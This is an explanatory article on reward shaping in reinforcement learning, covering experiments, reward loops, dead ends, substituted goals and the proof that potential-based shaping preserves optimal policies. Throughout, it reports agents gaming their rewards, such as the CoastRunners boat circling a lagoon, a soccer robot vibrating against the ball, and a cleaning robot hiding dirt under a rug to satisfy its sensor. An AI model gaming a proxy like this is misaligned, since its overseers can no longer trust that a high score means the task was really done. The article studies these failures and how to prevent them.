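*What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (2025) finds almost no benefit from shaping. The agent has to find a certain kind of object, and it receives a reward for success and a penalty for each step. Adding a reward for getting closer to the object improved the success rate by only 0.8% and SPL, which also accounts for how direct the successful routes are, by 2.5%. Evidently this agent could learn most of what it needed from the success reward and the step penalty, whereas the navigation agent of Jain and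 colleagues couldn't start learning from a similar reward.

### Aligning crystals

In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues, 2026), shaping affected only the speed of learning. The agent rotates a crystal in front of an X-ray beam until one of the crystal's main axes is within five degrees of the beam's direction. The agent's only input is the pattern of spots that the scattered X-rays make on a detector.

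The agent gets 100 points for aligning the crystal within 50 steps. The shaping reward at step t is

100(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) / (d₀√t)

where dₜ is the angle that remains after step t and d₀ is the angle at the start. Dividing by d₀ puts easy and hard starting positions on the same scale, and dividing by √t makes early progress worth more. For example, an agent that starts 40 degrees away and gets 10 degrees closer at each step earns 25, 17.7, 14.4 and 12.5 points. These add up to about 70, so the shaping total is somewhat smaller than the reward for finishing.

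Oppliger and colleagues compared this dense reward with a sparse reward of −1 per step and the same 100 points at the end. They used DrM, an algorithm designed for learning from images, to train agents to align a simulated cubic crystal, and did five runs with each reward. The agents learned faster with the dense reward, but both groups performed equally well by the end of training.

The target in this task is fairly easy to hit by accident. A cubic crystal has three equivalent axes, and either end of each can point toward the beam, which gives six targets. A circle with a radius of five degrees covers about 0.19% of a sphere, so the six targets together cover about 1.1%. An agent that turns the crystal at random should reach one often enough to learn from the sparse reward.

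### Hindsight Experience Replay

Designers can also make successes more common without changing the reward. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) does this by reinterpreting failed episodes. Suppose a robot arm tries to push a box to point A, but the box ends up at point B. The episode provides little information about how to reach A, but it is a good example of how to reach B.

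HER works with algorithms that learn from a memory of past steps. The policy receives both the state and the goal as input. After each episode, the algorithm stores every step with the original goal, then stores it again with a goal that the agent actually achieved and recomputes the reward. The relabeled steps are valid because the goal affects the agent's actions but not how the box moves in response. In the simplest version, the substitute goal is the box's final position. Choosing from the positions that the box reached after the stored step in the same episode worked better.

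In one toy task, an agent must turn a row of n bits into a target row by flipping one bit per step. Each step that doesn't reach the target earns −1. DQN alone solved the task only up to 13 bits, but DQN with HER solved it up to 50 bits, where the row has about 10¹⁵ possible states.

Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and pick up a box and hold it in the air. The reward was −1 whenever the object was away from its target and 0 otherwise. For the third task, they started half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper, which made early successes more likely. They used DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, and ran each condition five times. DDPG alone solved none of the tasks, but with HER it solved all three almost perfectly.

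"Hindsight Experience Replay" (HER) also tested replacing the sparse reward with shaped ones based on the object's distance from its target. Some penalized the distance itself, and others rewarded reducing it. DDPG failed on all three tasks with every version, with or without HER. Limiting the penalty for large distances didn't help, nor did adding a reward for moving the gripper toward the object.

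Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the shaped reward depends on distances throughout the episode, whereas success depends only on whether the object is close enough to the target at the end. Second, the shaped reward penalizes clumsy attempts. Suppose a box is 10 cm from its target and the arm knocks it 10 cm in a random direction. The box ends up about 12.7 cm from the target on average, so an arm that can't yet control the box does better by leaving it alone. Some of the trained arms did avoid touching the box. The sparse reward adds no penalty for a bad push.

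Distance rewards can also penalize moves that are part of a good solution. *Towards Safe Maneuvering of Double-Ackermann-Steering Robots with a Soft Actor-Critic Framework* (2025) trains a robot that, like a car being parked, may have to drive away from its goal to line up with it. The researchers therefore chose a sparse goal reward with HER and added penalties for unsafe behavior.

In the arm experiments, DDPG alone failed with both the sparse and the shaped reward, so the results don't show that shaping made it worse. Only the combination of a sparse reward and HER worked. A reviewer for NeurIPS, where the paper appeared, wanted to see HER combined with shaping on a task where shaping alone is known to work. Andrychowicz and colleagues note that earlier successes on hard manipulation tasks usually relied on more complicated rewards, such as one with five carefully weighted terms for stacking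 bricks. Even so, OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research*, which introduced a set of similar tasks for other researchers, made sparse rewards the default and recommended them over the dense versions.

HER requires that the algorithm can tell which goal each state achieves and that the task has many possible goals. Telling which goal a state achieves is easy when the goal is a position and the simulator reports where the box is. Vasan and colleagues point out that HER is harder to use when the agent sees only camera images.

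### Different algorithms, different winners

The best reward can also depend on the learning algorithm. In *Reinforcement Learning for Solving Robotic Reaching Tasks in the Neurorobotics Platform*, Szép, Lauenburg and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated arm with SAC and with TD3, an improved version of DDPG. The sparse and dense rewards both gave 1 for a hit, but for a miss the sparse reward gave 0 and the dense reward gave the negative of the remaining distance.

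With three movable joints and no HER, TD3 got within 5 cm of the target in 54.2% of attempts with the dense reward and 38.1% with the sparse one. SAC did better with the sparse reward, succeeding in 64.6% of attempts compared with 45.4% for the dense one, though it learned about equally fast with both. In this setting, HER improved TD3's results but worsened SAC's, so neither the dense reward nor HER was a reliable improvement.

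Two features of the experiment made the sparse reward easier to learn from. Each episode was a single movement, so the agent didn't have to work out which of many steps had earned the reward. The researchers counted anything within 20 cm as a hit at first and tightened the limit as the arm improved, which kept successes frequent. They trained only one model per combination, so repeating the runs might change the ranking.

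### When the penalties are the problem

An agent can also fail because it has learned that acting is risky. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in a simulated café where each had to order at the counter or take a seat, and then leave. The other customers followed an arbitrary rule, such as which door to use, and the agent had to work it out from their behaviour and from the sanctions for breaking it. The agent earned 10 points for each of its two goals and lost 0.1 per step, 5 per collision and 20 per violation of the rule. The shaping reward was 6 for each step closer to the current goal and −6 for each step away.

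They trained DQN for a million steps on each of 50 rules, with one run per rule for each of two network designs. Shaping raised task success, which gives half credit for reaching one goal, from 10.7% to 39.0% with the simpler network and from 16.0% to 54.7% with the other. But the share of episodes in which the agent reached both goals without breaking the rule, as intended, barely changed with the simpler network (8.0% to 8.7%) and fell with the other (12.7% to 7.3%).

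The agents didn't need shaping to find the goals. When Li and colleagues removed the penalties for collisions and violations but kept the sparse goal rewards, task success was 100% with the simpler network and 98.3% with the other. With the penalties in place, the unshaped agents spent about 55% of their steps waiting. The penalty for one violation equals the reward for reaching both goals, so an agent that hasn't learned the rule has good reason to wait. Shaping probably changes this, because four steps toward a goal add 24 points, more than a violation subtracts. With shaping, the agents started moving again but were no better at following the rule.

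## How can a shaping reward lead an agent to the wrong goal?

A shaping reward can change the optimum, so that some unwanted behavior earns more under the combined reward R' than the intended behavior does. It can also leave the optimum unchanged but create a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve even though a better policy exists. An agent that learns by small improvements can get stuck there.

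These failures can look identical to someone watching the agent. To tell them apart, the designer can compare the returns of the intended and learned behaviors under R'. If the learned behavior has a higher return, the reward is misspecified and further training won't help. If it has a lower return, the agent has failed to learn, and better exploration might fix the problem.

### Reward loops

In a reward loop, the agent repeatedly returns to an earlier state and collects the same shaping reward. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes training an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point.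 They pointed out that their reward function rewarded this behavior.

Suppose the bonus is 1 point for each meter gained and the goal is far away. On a circle with a radius of 20 meters, half of each lap brings the bicycle 40 meters closer and earns 40 points, and the other half takes the bicycle back without a penalty. A lap is about 126 meters long, so circling earns roughly a third of a point per meter, and this rate is the same for any radius. Riding straight to the goal earns 1 point per meter, but only until the bicycle arrives. Under these assumptions, riding nearly to the goal and circling there would have earned even more, so the agent probably hadn't found the best policy for its reward either.

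The corridor shows how small a bonus can be and still cause a loop. Give the agent a bonus c for each step to the right and nothing for a step to the left, and suppose it has reached the last cell before the goal. Finishing pays 1 + c. If the agent steps back and forth forever instead, it collects the bonus on every second step:

γc + γ³c + γ⁵c + … = γc / (1 − γ²)

With γ at 0.99, this is about 49.7c. Looping therefore returns more than finishing once c exceeds about 0.0205, or 2% of the goal reward. The best policy is then to walk up to the goal, collecting the bonus at each step, and stay just short of it.

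A designer who checks only the direct walk could easily miss this problem. With c at 0.0205, the bonuses on that walk have a discounted total of 0.37, less than half of the 0.826 that the goal is worth from the start. To see the problem, the designer also has to consider routes that never finish.

A step penalty doesn't necessarily prevent loops. Klassen gives an undiscounted example with a penalty of 1 per step, a bonus of 3 for moving in the right direction and a reward of 100 at the goal. A step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so each round trip gains the agent 1, and enough round trips will earn more than any goal reward. The loop would gain nothing if the bonus were at most 2, the total penalty for the two steps in a round trip.

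Subgoal bonuses can cause the same problem. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) recounts a case from a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, in which a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. If the robot touches the ball on every second step and γ is 0.99, a bonus of 0.02 per touch is worth about as much in the long run as a single reward of 1 for scoring. The 1999 paper traces several well-known shaping failures to rewards that are not differences in potential. A reward that was such a difference would subtract roughly as much when the robot left the ball as it had added when the robot reached it.

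Sometimes the environment restores the subgoal on its own. In *AI Finds A Way*, Mikayel Samvelyan describes agents trained on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The designers rewarded them for damaging the health or shields of enemy units. The shields of one type of army, the Protoss, regenerate over time. The agents let these shields recover and damaged them again instead of destroying the units when they could.

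A bonus given on every visit also fails when the task requires only one visit. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) studies a grid in which an agent should water tomatoes. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. A reward function learned from preferences rewarded every entry to a tomato cell, and the resulting policy stayed in one such cell while the other tomatoes went dry.

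Designers still use one-sided bonuses like the one in the bicycle example. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives a robot arm a bonus whenever it gets closer to the target, but no extra penalty when it moves away. The arm has to reach around pillars, and a penalty for moving away would discourage those detours.

That reward also includes a penalty equal to the distance at every step, which offers some protection. If the arm is at distance d, moves away by x and comes back, it gains λx from the bonus and loses 2d + x in distance penalties. The loop increases its total reward only if λ is greater than 1 + 2d/x. Far from the target, λ would have to be very large. At three centimeters, where the episode is about to end in success, a three-centimeter loop would produce a net gain for any λ above 3, although the arm would give up its success bonus.

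The underwater vehicle in *Digital Twin Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2025) earns a reward for each forward step and nothing for standing still or moving back, with no penalty for distance. Because the reward is proportional to how far along the course the vehicle is, moving back and forth would earn the most right in front of the exit. Whether that would earn more than leaving depends on the size of the exit reward.

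### Staying near the goal

If a shaping reward pays the agent just for being in a good place, the agent doesn't need a loop. Suppose the corridor agent earns 0.02 for every step it spends within a few cells of the goal. If it never finishes, the total is

0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2

compared with 1 for finishing. The break-even point is a proximity reward of only 0.01 per step.

The agent can gain more reward by delaying success, because success ends the episode and stops the proximity reward. Vasan and colleagues' contact reward avoids this problem because the episode continues after the arm reaches its target.

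In a recent example from navigation, *Sight Over Site* (Kuhlmann, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) trains a four-legged inspection robot to find a position from which it can see a given target. The robot gets 10 points for success and loses 10 for a collision or for taking more than 100 steps. It also loses 0.05 per step and gains 2.5 for each meter it gets closer to the best viewing position. An orientation reward is positive when the robot faces the target and negative when it faces away.

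At full scale, the orientation reward would be 1 point per step for looking straight at the target. A robot that stood still and looked straight at the target for 100 steps would finish with 85 points, even after the penalty for running out of time. A robot that succeeded in 20 steps would get at most 46.5 points, including no more than 17.5 for progress because it can move at most 0.35 meters per step.

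Kuhlmann and colleagues therefore had good reason to scale positive orientation rewards down to a fifth. This reduces the total for waiting to 5, which is less than the reward for success. But a robot that has not yet learned to avoid obstacles gets about −10 for an early collision, so it can still do better by waiting. They also subtract 0.5 when the robot has hardly moved in the last three steps, because it would otherwise rotate in place until the timeout to collect the orientation reward. With this penalty, a robot that stands still loses at least 0.35 per step.

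An agent's skill also mattered in a block-stacking task. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another. In one version of the reward, the arm earned 0.25 per step for holding the first brick at least three centimeters above the table and 1 per step once the bricks were stacked. While designing the rewards, they found that the arm sometimes held on to the brick without stacking it, because stacking meant losing the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward.

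Suppose the arm is holding the brick with 100 steps left. Ignoring discounting, it earns 25 points if it keeps holding. If it spends 10 unrewarded steps stacking the brick and succeeds, it earns 90. The best policy is to stack. But if a failed attempt means dropping the brick and earning nothing more, stacking is worth trying only if the arm succeeds more than about 28% of the time. An arm that is still less reliable than that earns more by holding on, so it gets no practice at stacking.

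### Ending the episode early

Negative per-step rewards create the opposite incentive, to end the episode early. If each step gives a reward of −1 and a crash gives −50 and ends the episode, crashing beats any route to the goal that is more than 50 steps longer than the route to the crash. With a wall five steps away, the agent's total reward is −55 if it crashes and −60 if it walks to a goal 60 steps away. A reward for reaching the goal raises the threshold by the same amount, so with a goal reward of 10, crashing is better only when the route to the goal is more than 60 steps longer.

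Discounting also raises the distance at which crashing becomes the better choice. With γ at 0.99, an immediate crash with a penalty of 50 is better only if the goal is at least 69 steps away. Discounted step penalties of 1 can never add up to more than 100, so an immediate crash with a penalty above 100 is never better.

The navigation agent of Jain and colleagues learned to stop at its first step. This was a good policy for an agent that could hardly ever find the goal, although agents that could find it earned more reward.

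Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, shows that this kind of failure can look similar to a changed optimum. The agent starts in one corner of a 5 × 5 grid and gets 10 points for reaching the opposite corner, eight steps away. Every other step carries a penalty of 0.1, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. Falling into either of two pits ends the episode, normally with a penalty of 10, but Jueng also tried rewarding the agent for falling in.

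With a reward of 5 for a pit, the agent ended up in one in all 10 training runs. Yet the goal was still the better choice. The nearest pit is four steps away, so the returns are:

- Pit: 0.95³ × 5 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) ≈ 4.00
- Goal: 0.95⁷ × 10 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) ≈ 6.38

The agent tends to find a pit first because the pits are closer than the goal. It then keeps heading there, and each fall ends the episode before the agent can find the goal. If the pit reward is above 7.774, falling in is the best policy, so an agent that jumps into a pit at a reward of 20 has learned what its reward function specifies. At a reward of 5, the agent behaves the same way even though falling in is not optimal. Jueng could tell the two cases apart only by computing the optimal policy. More exploration could correct the agent at 5, but at 20 it would only make the agent more certain to choose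 the pit.

### Dead ends

A shaping reward based on distance can also lead an agent into a dead end. Suppose a long wall in a grid separates an agent from a goal two cells away, and the only opening is six cells to the side. The shaping reward is 0.1 times the change in distance, measured as the number of steps to the goal if the wall weren't there.

To reach the goal, the agent has to take six steps along the wall, increasing its distance from 2 to 8, and then eight more through the opening and back. Reaching the goal earns 1. With γ at 0.99, the whole route is worth about 1.02 and pushing against the wall forever is worth nothing, so the best policy is to go around. But the agent loses about 0.59 on the first six steps, and it gains nothing from them if it turns back before the opening. An agent that has never reached the goal from there learns that every step along the wall is bad.

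With a penalty for distance, going to the wall and staying there can be the best policy. An agent that stays two cells from the goal receives a penalty of 2 per step, or a discounted total of 200. Suppose the opening is now 14 cells to the side. The detour takes 30 steps, most of them much farther from the goal than the wall is, and the discounted penalties total about 222. The discounted goal reward is only 0.75, which doesn't make up the difference. The detour is worthwhile only if the designer multiplies the distance penalty by a weight below about 0.034.

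*Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) describes a robot that got stuck this way in a maze that required an S-shaped path. When the reward was based on straight-line distance to the goal, the robot walked directly toward the goal and pressed against the nearest wall. The researchers then placed ten waypoints along the correct path and rewarded progress from each to the next, so the robot also earned reward on parts of the path that led away from the goal.

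That solution and measuring distance along the shortest path both require knowing the route in advance. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) cites maze experiments by Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt in which PPO learned better with shortest-path distance than with simple distance.

An agent can reach a dead end without being physically stuck. When Popov and colleagues rewarded their arm for approaching and grasping the first brick but not for carrying it to the second, it learned to grasp quickly and got no further. An arm that got only the grasping and stacking rewards also learned to grasp, but very slowly. In both versions, the reward per step was four times as large for stacking as for holding, so stopping at the grasp was probably a local optimum.

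A further experiment supports this. Without changing the rewards, Popov and colleagues started some episodes with the brick already in the gripper. Some arms then learned the full task even with only the grasping and stacking rewards. The reward had been good enough for those arms, but they had lacked experience of the later stages.

Published descriptions often don't make clear which kind of failure occurred. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that rewards for keeping near the center of the lane, which help a car learn to stay on the road, may combine with safety rewards to make it persistently follow other vehicles at low speed. The survey describes this as a local optimum. But if following slowly avoids enough penalties, it could earn more reward than overtaking, and the optimum itself would have changed. The survey notes separately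 that shaping can change how a reward function ranks behaviors.

### Substituted goals

An agent can also pursue a proxy at the expense of the goal it stands for. The best-known example is the boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The agent played CoastRunners, a racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect this aim anyway.

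The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players. As in any reward loop, each lap added to the total. If a full course had 60 equally valuable targets, 20 laps of the lagoon would earn the same reward, and every further lap would earn more.

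DeepMind (2020) presents the boat as an example of a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. The targets were supposed to work as a shaping reward, but the agent's only reward was the game score, with no separate task reward for finishing. The designer therefore couldn't have fixed the problem by reducing λ. *AI Finds A Way* adds that the outcome also depended on the course. The same reward might have produced a normal race if there had been no lagoon or the targets had been in different places.

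The substitute can also be a stage of the real task. In the dungeon game NetHack, the final goal is to retrieve an amulet and return to the surface. Agents achieve this so rarely that they learn nothing from a reward for it alone, so researchers commonly train them on a score that counts kills, gold and descent through the dungeon. According to *AI Finds A Way*, many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters.

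A simple measurement error in a shaping reward can teach an agent the wrong goal. The block-stacking arm was supposed to earn its grasping reward by lifting a brick. In one version, Popov and colleagues calculated the reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over, presumably because this raised the reference point without lifting the brick. In another case, the rewards for reaching and grasping led the arm to complete both subgoals as specified, but with a grip that was unsuitable for stacking.

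A policy-preserving shaping reward doesn't always solve the problem in these examples. Osei (2026) tests one such case in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A cleaning robot moves around a 5 × 5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can pick up dirt and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The robot's reward comes from a sensor that counts clean-looking cells, so the reward rises whether the robot covers the dirt or picks it up. Delivering dirt to the bin doesn't raise the reward further.

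Osei added potential-based shaping to guide the robot toward dirt, and toward the bin when it was carrying some. After 500 episodes of training, the robot had a sensor score of 23 but had delivered no dirt. In its final test it covered two patches. The sensor reward couldn't prevent this because covering dirt earned almost the same score as delivering it. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that always covered dirt had an average sensor score of 24.0 and delivered no patches, while one that always delivered dirt had an average score of 23.9 and delivered an average of 3.6 patches.

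The wrong goal here came from the task reward, which was already a poor proxy. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policies for any task reward it is added to, so the shaping reward did not introduce a new goal. The robot was also more likely to discover the shortcut first, because covering dirt takes one action while delivering it takes a sequence of correct ones.

### Why tuning the weight is fragile

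In many of these failures, the intended behavior is still the best if λ is small enough, but how small depends on details of training that have nothing to do with what the designer wants. The table gives the largest safe bonus for a step toward the goal in the corridor, where the goal reward is 1.

| Setting | Largest safe bonus |
| --- | --- |
| γ = 0.9 | 0.268 |
| γ = 0.99 | 0.0205 |
| γ = 0.999 | 0.0020 |
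| γ = 0.99, with 20 steps left at the last cell | 0.124 |
| γ = 0.99, with a final step that succeeds one time in ten | 0.0020 |

Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.999 makes the agent give more weight to later rewards and reduces the largest safe bonus by a factor of more than 130. Without any discounting or time limit, no positive bonus is safe. A designer who raises γ to help the agent reach a more distant goal could therefore make it loop to collect a bonus that was harmless at the lower γ.

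The 20-step limit raises the threshold because a short episode leaves less time to collect bonuses by looping. This assumes that the agent must either finish at once or loop until time runs out. If it can see how much time is left, it can loop for most of the episode and finish at the last opportunity. Each round trip then delays the goal reward by two steps and earns one extra bonus, which is worthwhile whenever c exceeds 0.0205. In this case, the time limit no longer raises the threshold for looping, although the agent does finish in the end.

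The last row of the table shows the effect of skill, assuming that a failed final step ends the episode with no reward. A novice that succeeds one time in ten gains, on average, a tenth as much from trying, so a bonus ten times smaller is enough to keep it looping. As with the block-stacking arm, a weight that is safe for a skilled agent can prevent a novice from becoming skilled.

A very small weight also removes much of the benefit of shaping. With a bonus of 0.02, just below the threshold for γ = 0.99, the difference between the Q-values of going right and going left at the start of the corridor is about 0.012, compared with 0.008 without the bonus. That increase would make little difference to an agent with a noisy value estimate. Forbes and colleagues similarly note that lowering the weight until the unwanted behavior disappears can make the extra reward less useful and, in general,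 doesn't guarantee that the best policy is unchanged.

Most practical reward functions have several weighted terms, and changing one weight can expose a problem with another. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe an agent riding a bicycle that gets one reward for balancing and another for reaching its goal. The balancing rewards could add up to more than the goal reward, and if turning toward the goal risks a fall, the best policy might be to keep riding in circles. The slides suggest adjusting the scale of each reward but call this tricky in practice.

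In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers first gave simulated cars a large reward for speed, and the cars accelerated constantly and soon crashed. They then made the speed reward much smaller. In the final stage of training, the cars learned to change lanes to survive longer, but could get stuck switching endlessly between two or three lanes when there was no traffic beside them. To stop this, the researchers added a constant reward for driving in the rightmost lane.

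## Which shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

A designer can avoid tuning the weight by building the shaping reward from a potential function Φ, which assigns each state a number for how promising it is. The shaping reward for a step from state s to state s' is

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding this F to the reward R never changes which policies are optimal. This holds for any Φ, even one that rewards moving away from the goal, and for any weight λ, because λΦ is itself a potential function. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace the result, which the 1999 paper rediscovered, to a 1975 paper by Porteus.

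### The cancelling sum

The simplest proof adds up the shaping rewards along one episode. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. The same happens to every later potential except the last, so after n steps the total is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

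If the episode never ends, the first term shrinks to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. If the episode ends, the term is zero as long as the final state has a potential of 0. In both cases, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent can't influence its starting state, so every policy gets the same total shaping reward.

In the corridor, let Φ rise evenly from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. An agent that walks straight to the goal collects shaping rewards worth exactly 1, and so does an agent that loops forever. The first agent also collects the goal reward, so its return is 1.826, compared with 1 for the looping agent.

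Some of the individual shaping rewards look wrong. An agent that keeps walking into the wall at the start gets 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = 0.01 each time, which adds up to 0.01 / (1 − 0.99), again 1, over an endless episode. Stepping back and forth next to the goal forever earns 0.05 in total, the same as the single step that finishes the episode. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns against the common claim that a loop earns no shaping reward. A loop can earn some, but looping doesn't increase the total shaping reward a policy collects.

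Klassen demonstrates the fix on the undiscounted example from the previous section, in which a bonus of 3 for each step forward outweighed a step penalty of 1. With potential-based shaping, the agent also loses 3 for each step back. The net reward is then 2 for a step forward and −4 for a step back, so a round trip totals −2, which is the sum of the penalties for the two steps.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* compares the two forms on a 9 × 9 grid, divided in one task by a wall and in another by a line of lava, with a single opening. Some agents got a bonus whenever their straight-line distance to the goal shrank and no penalty when it grew. Others got potential-based shaping computed from the same distance. None of the 20 agents with the one-sided bonus learned either task. Agents with potential-based shaping reached a final success rate of 97% for the wall and 61% for the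 lava, but agents with no shaping did slightly better on both.

The one-sided bonus failed because the agent could keep earning reward by moving back and forth between two cells, which the cancelling sum rules out. Each round trip takes six actions in this grid, because the agent has to turn around, and earns up to 0.118. Repeating it forever is worth about 2.0, while reaching the goal earns at most 1.

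These agents could see only a small area around themselves, whereas the 1999 theorem is about policies that know the full state. The cancelling sum holds for every possible path regardless of what the agent sees, so it also applies to agents with a limited view.

### The same result from the Q-values

The other standard proof, which Klassen sets out step by step, uses the Bellman equation. This equation describes the Q-values of the best policy, written Q\*. The Q-value of an action equals the expected reward plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state:

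Q\*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q\*(s', a')]

Here E is the average over the states the action might lead to, and the maximum is over the next action a'. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and inside the brackets add γΦ(s') and subtract it again:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s', a') − Φ(s'))]

The subtracted Φ(s') can go inside the maximum because it is the same for every next action. The terms after R are the shaping reward F, so Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) satisfies the Bellman equation for the combined reward R + F. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) is the optimal Q-function of the shaped task.

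Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from every Q-value in a state, so the best action stays the best. At the start of the corridor, where Φ is −1, the Q-value of going right rises from 0.826 to 1.826 and that of going left from 0.818 to 1.818. The same shift applies to the Q-values of any fixed policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays exactly as close to optimal as it was.

The gap between the two actions is 0.008 before and after shaping. Yet in an earlier section, a reward for the change in distance raised this gap to about 0.19. That reward was not quite potential-based, because it left out γ. Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Shaping*, notes that designers sometimes skip the discount. The effect of doing so can be seen by splitting the reward in two:

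Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s')

The term in brackets doesn't change the best policy. The remaining term rewards the agent at every step for being in a state with a high potential or, if Φ is minus the distance, gives it a small penalty for being far away. This penalty widened the gap, and it can change the best policy. In the earlier example, the goal is two cells away behind a wall, with an opening 14 cells to the side. The detour earns a discounted goal reward of 0.75, but the rewards for changes in distance along the way add up to −0.22. If the designer gives them a weight above about 3.4, staying at the wall becomes the best policy. With γ in the formula, no weight can make staying there the best policy.

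### What goes wrong with any other shaping reward

Conversely, if a shaping reward F can't be written as γΦ(s') − Φ(s), adding it changes the best policy in at least one environment. The environment includes the task reward and the rules for what each action does, and the designer of F is assumed to know neither.

A small construction shows why. Take any shaping reward F(s, s') that depends on the two states, let g be a state that ends the episode, and define Φ(s) as −F(s, g), with Φ(g) = 0. Suppose that for some pair of states, F(s, s') differs from γΦ(s') − Φ(s) by an amount ε. Now build an environment in which the agent in s can either go directly to g or go to s' first and then to g. The direct route collects shaping of

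F(s, g) = −Φ(s)

and the route through s' collects

F(s, s') + γF(s', g) = F(s, s') − γΦ(s')

The two shaping totals differ by exactly ε. If the route with the smaller shaping total earns ε/2 more task reward, the other route still has the higher combined reward, so the agent takes the wrong route.

If F also depends on the action, shaping can change the best policy in an even simpler environment. Suppose two actions lead from s to the same next state, but F is larger for one of them. If the task reward is slightly higher for the other action, the agent will choose the wrong one.

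A shaping reward that is not potential-based can still leave the best policy unchanged in a given task. A bonus of 0.01 for each step to the right does so in the corridor, because looping gives a higher return than reaching the goal only when the bonus exceeds 2.05% of the goal reward. If the designer lowers the goal reward from 1 to 0.4, the threshold drops to 0.0082, and the same bonus makes the agent loop. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, other transformations "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the task.

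Some shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged only under the dynamics they were designed for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that rewards can be moved between the possible outcomes of an action without affecting the best policy, as long as the average stays the same. For example, suppose a robot's attempt to step forward succeeds 80% of the time. A shaping reward of 1 for success and −4 for failure averages zero, so it doesn't affect the best policy. But if the designer fits better wheels and the success rate rises to 90%, the same shaping reward averages 0.5 per attempt, which gives the robot a reason to keep attempting. A potential-based reward would still leave the best policy unchanged. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) stresses that this guarantee holds whatever the dynamics and wherever the agent starts, as it does for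 multiplying all rewards by a positive constant.

*Reward Shaping* calls the converse partial because Ng, Harada and Russell assumed "complete" transition dynamics when they derived it.

### The 1999 experiments

The theorem doesn't specify which potential to use, but the Q-value proof suggests setting Φ(s) to the value of each state under the best policy. Every state in the shaped task then has a value of zero, and the agent only has to look one step ahead. The designer doesn't know these values in advance, so Ng, Harada and Russell tested rough estimates of them in two grid tasks that Klassen describes.

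In the first, the agent crosses a square grid from one corner to the opposite one. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Each step costs 1, and there is no discounting. Trying to move toward the goal makes about 0.8 cells of progress per step on average, so a reasonable estimate of a state's value is

Φ₀(s) = −(distance to goal) / 0.8

where the distance counts horizontal and vertical steps.

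With this potential, a step closer to the goal receives a shaping reward of 1.25 and a step reward of −1, for a total of 0.25. A step farther away totals −2.25. Away from the edges, an attempt to move toward the goal has an average reward of 0, and an attempt to move away averages −2. The agent can therefore learn which action is better from the immediate rewards, though it may need several tries because it sometimes doesn't move in the direction it chose.

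They also tried half of Φ₀, which underestimates the cost of the remaining route. In the second task, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. If t is a guess at the number of steps for the whole route and k is the number of flags collected so far, their potential was

Φ₀(s) = −t(5 − k − 0.5) / 5

The potential is calculated as if the route had five equal legs and the agent were halfway through the current one. It starts at −0.9t and rises by 0.2t with each flag, so the agent gets a bonus for each flag and nothing in between. A more finely tuned potential was also tested.

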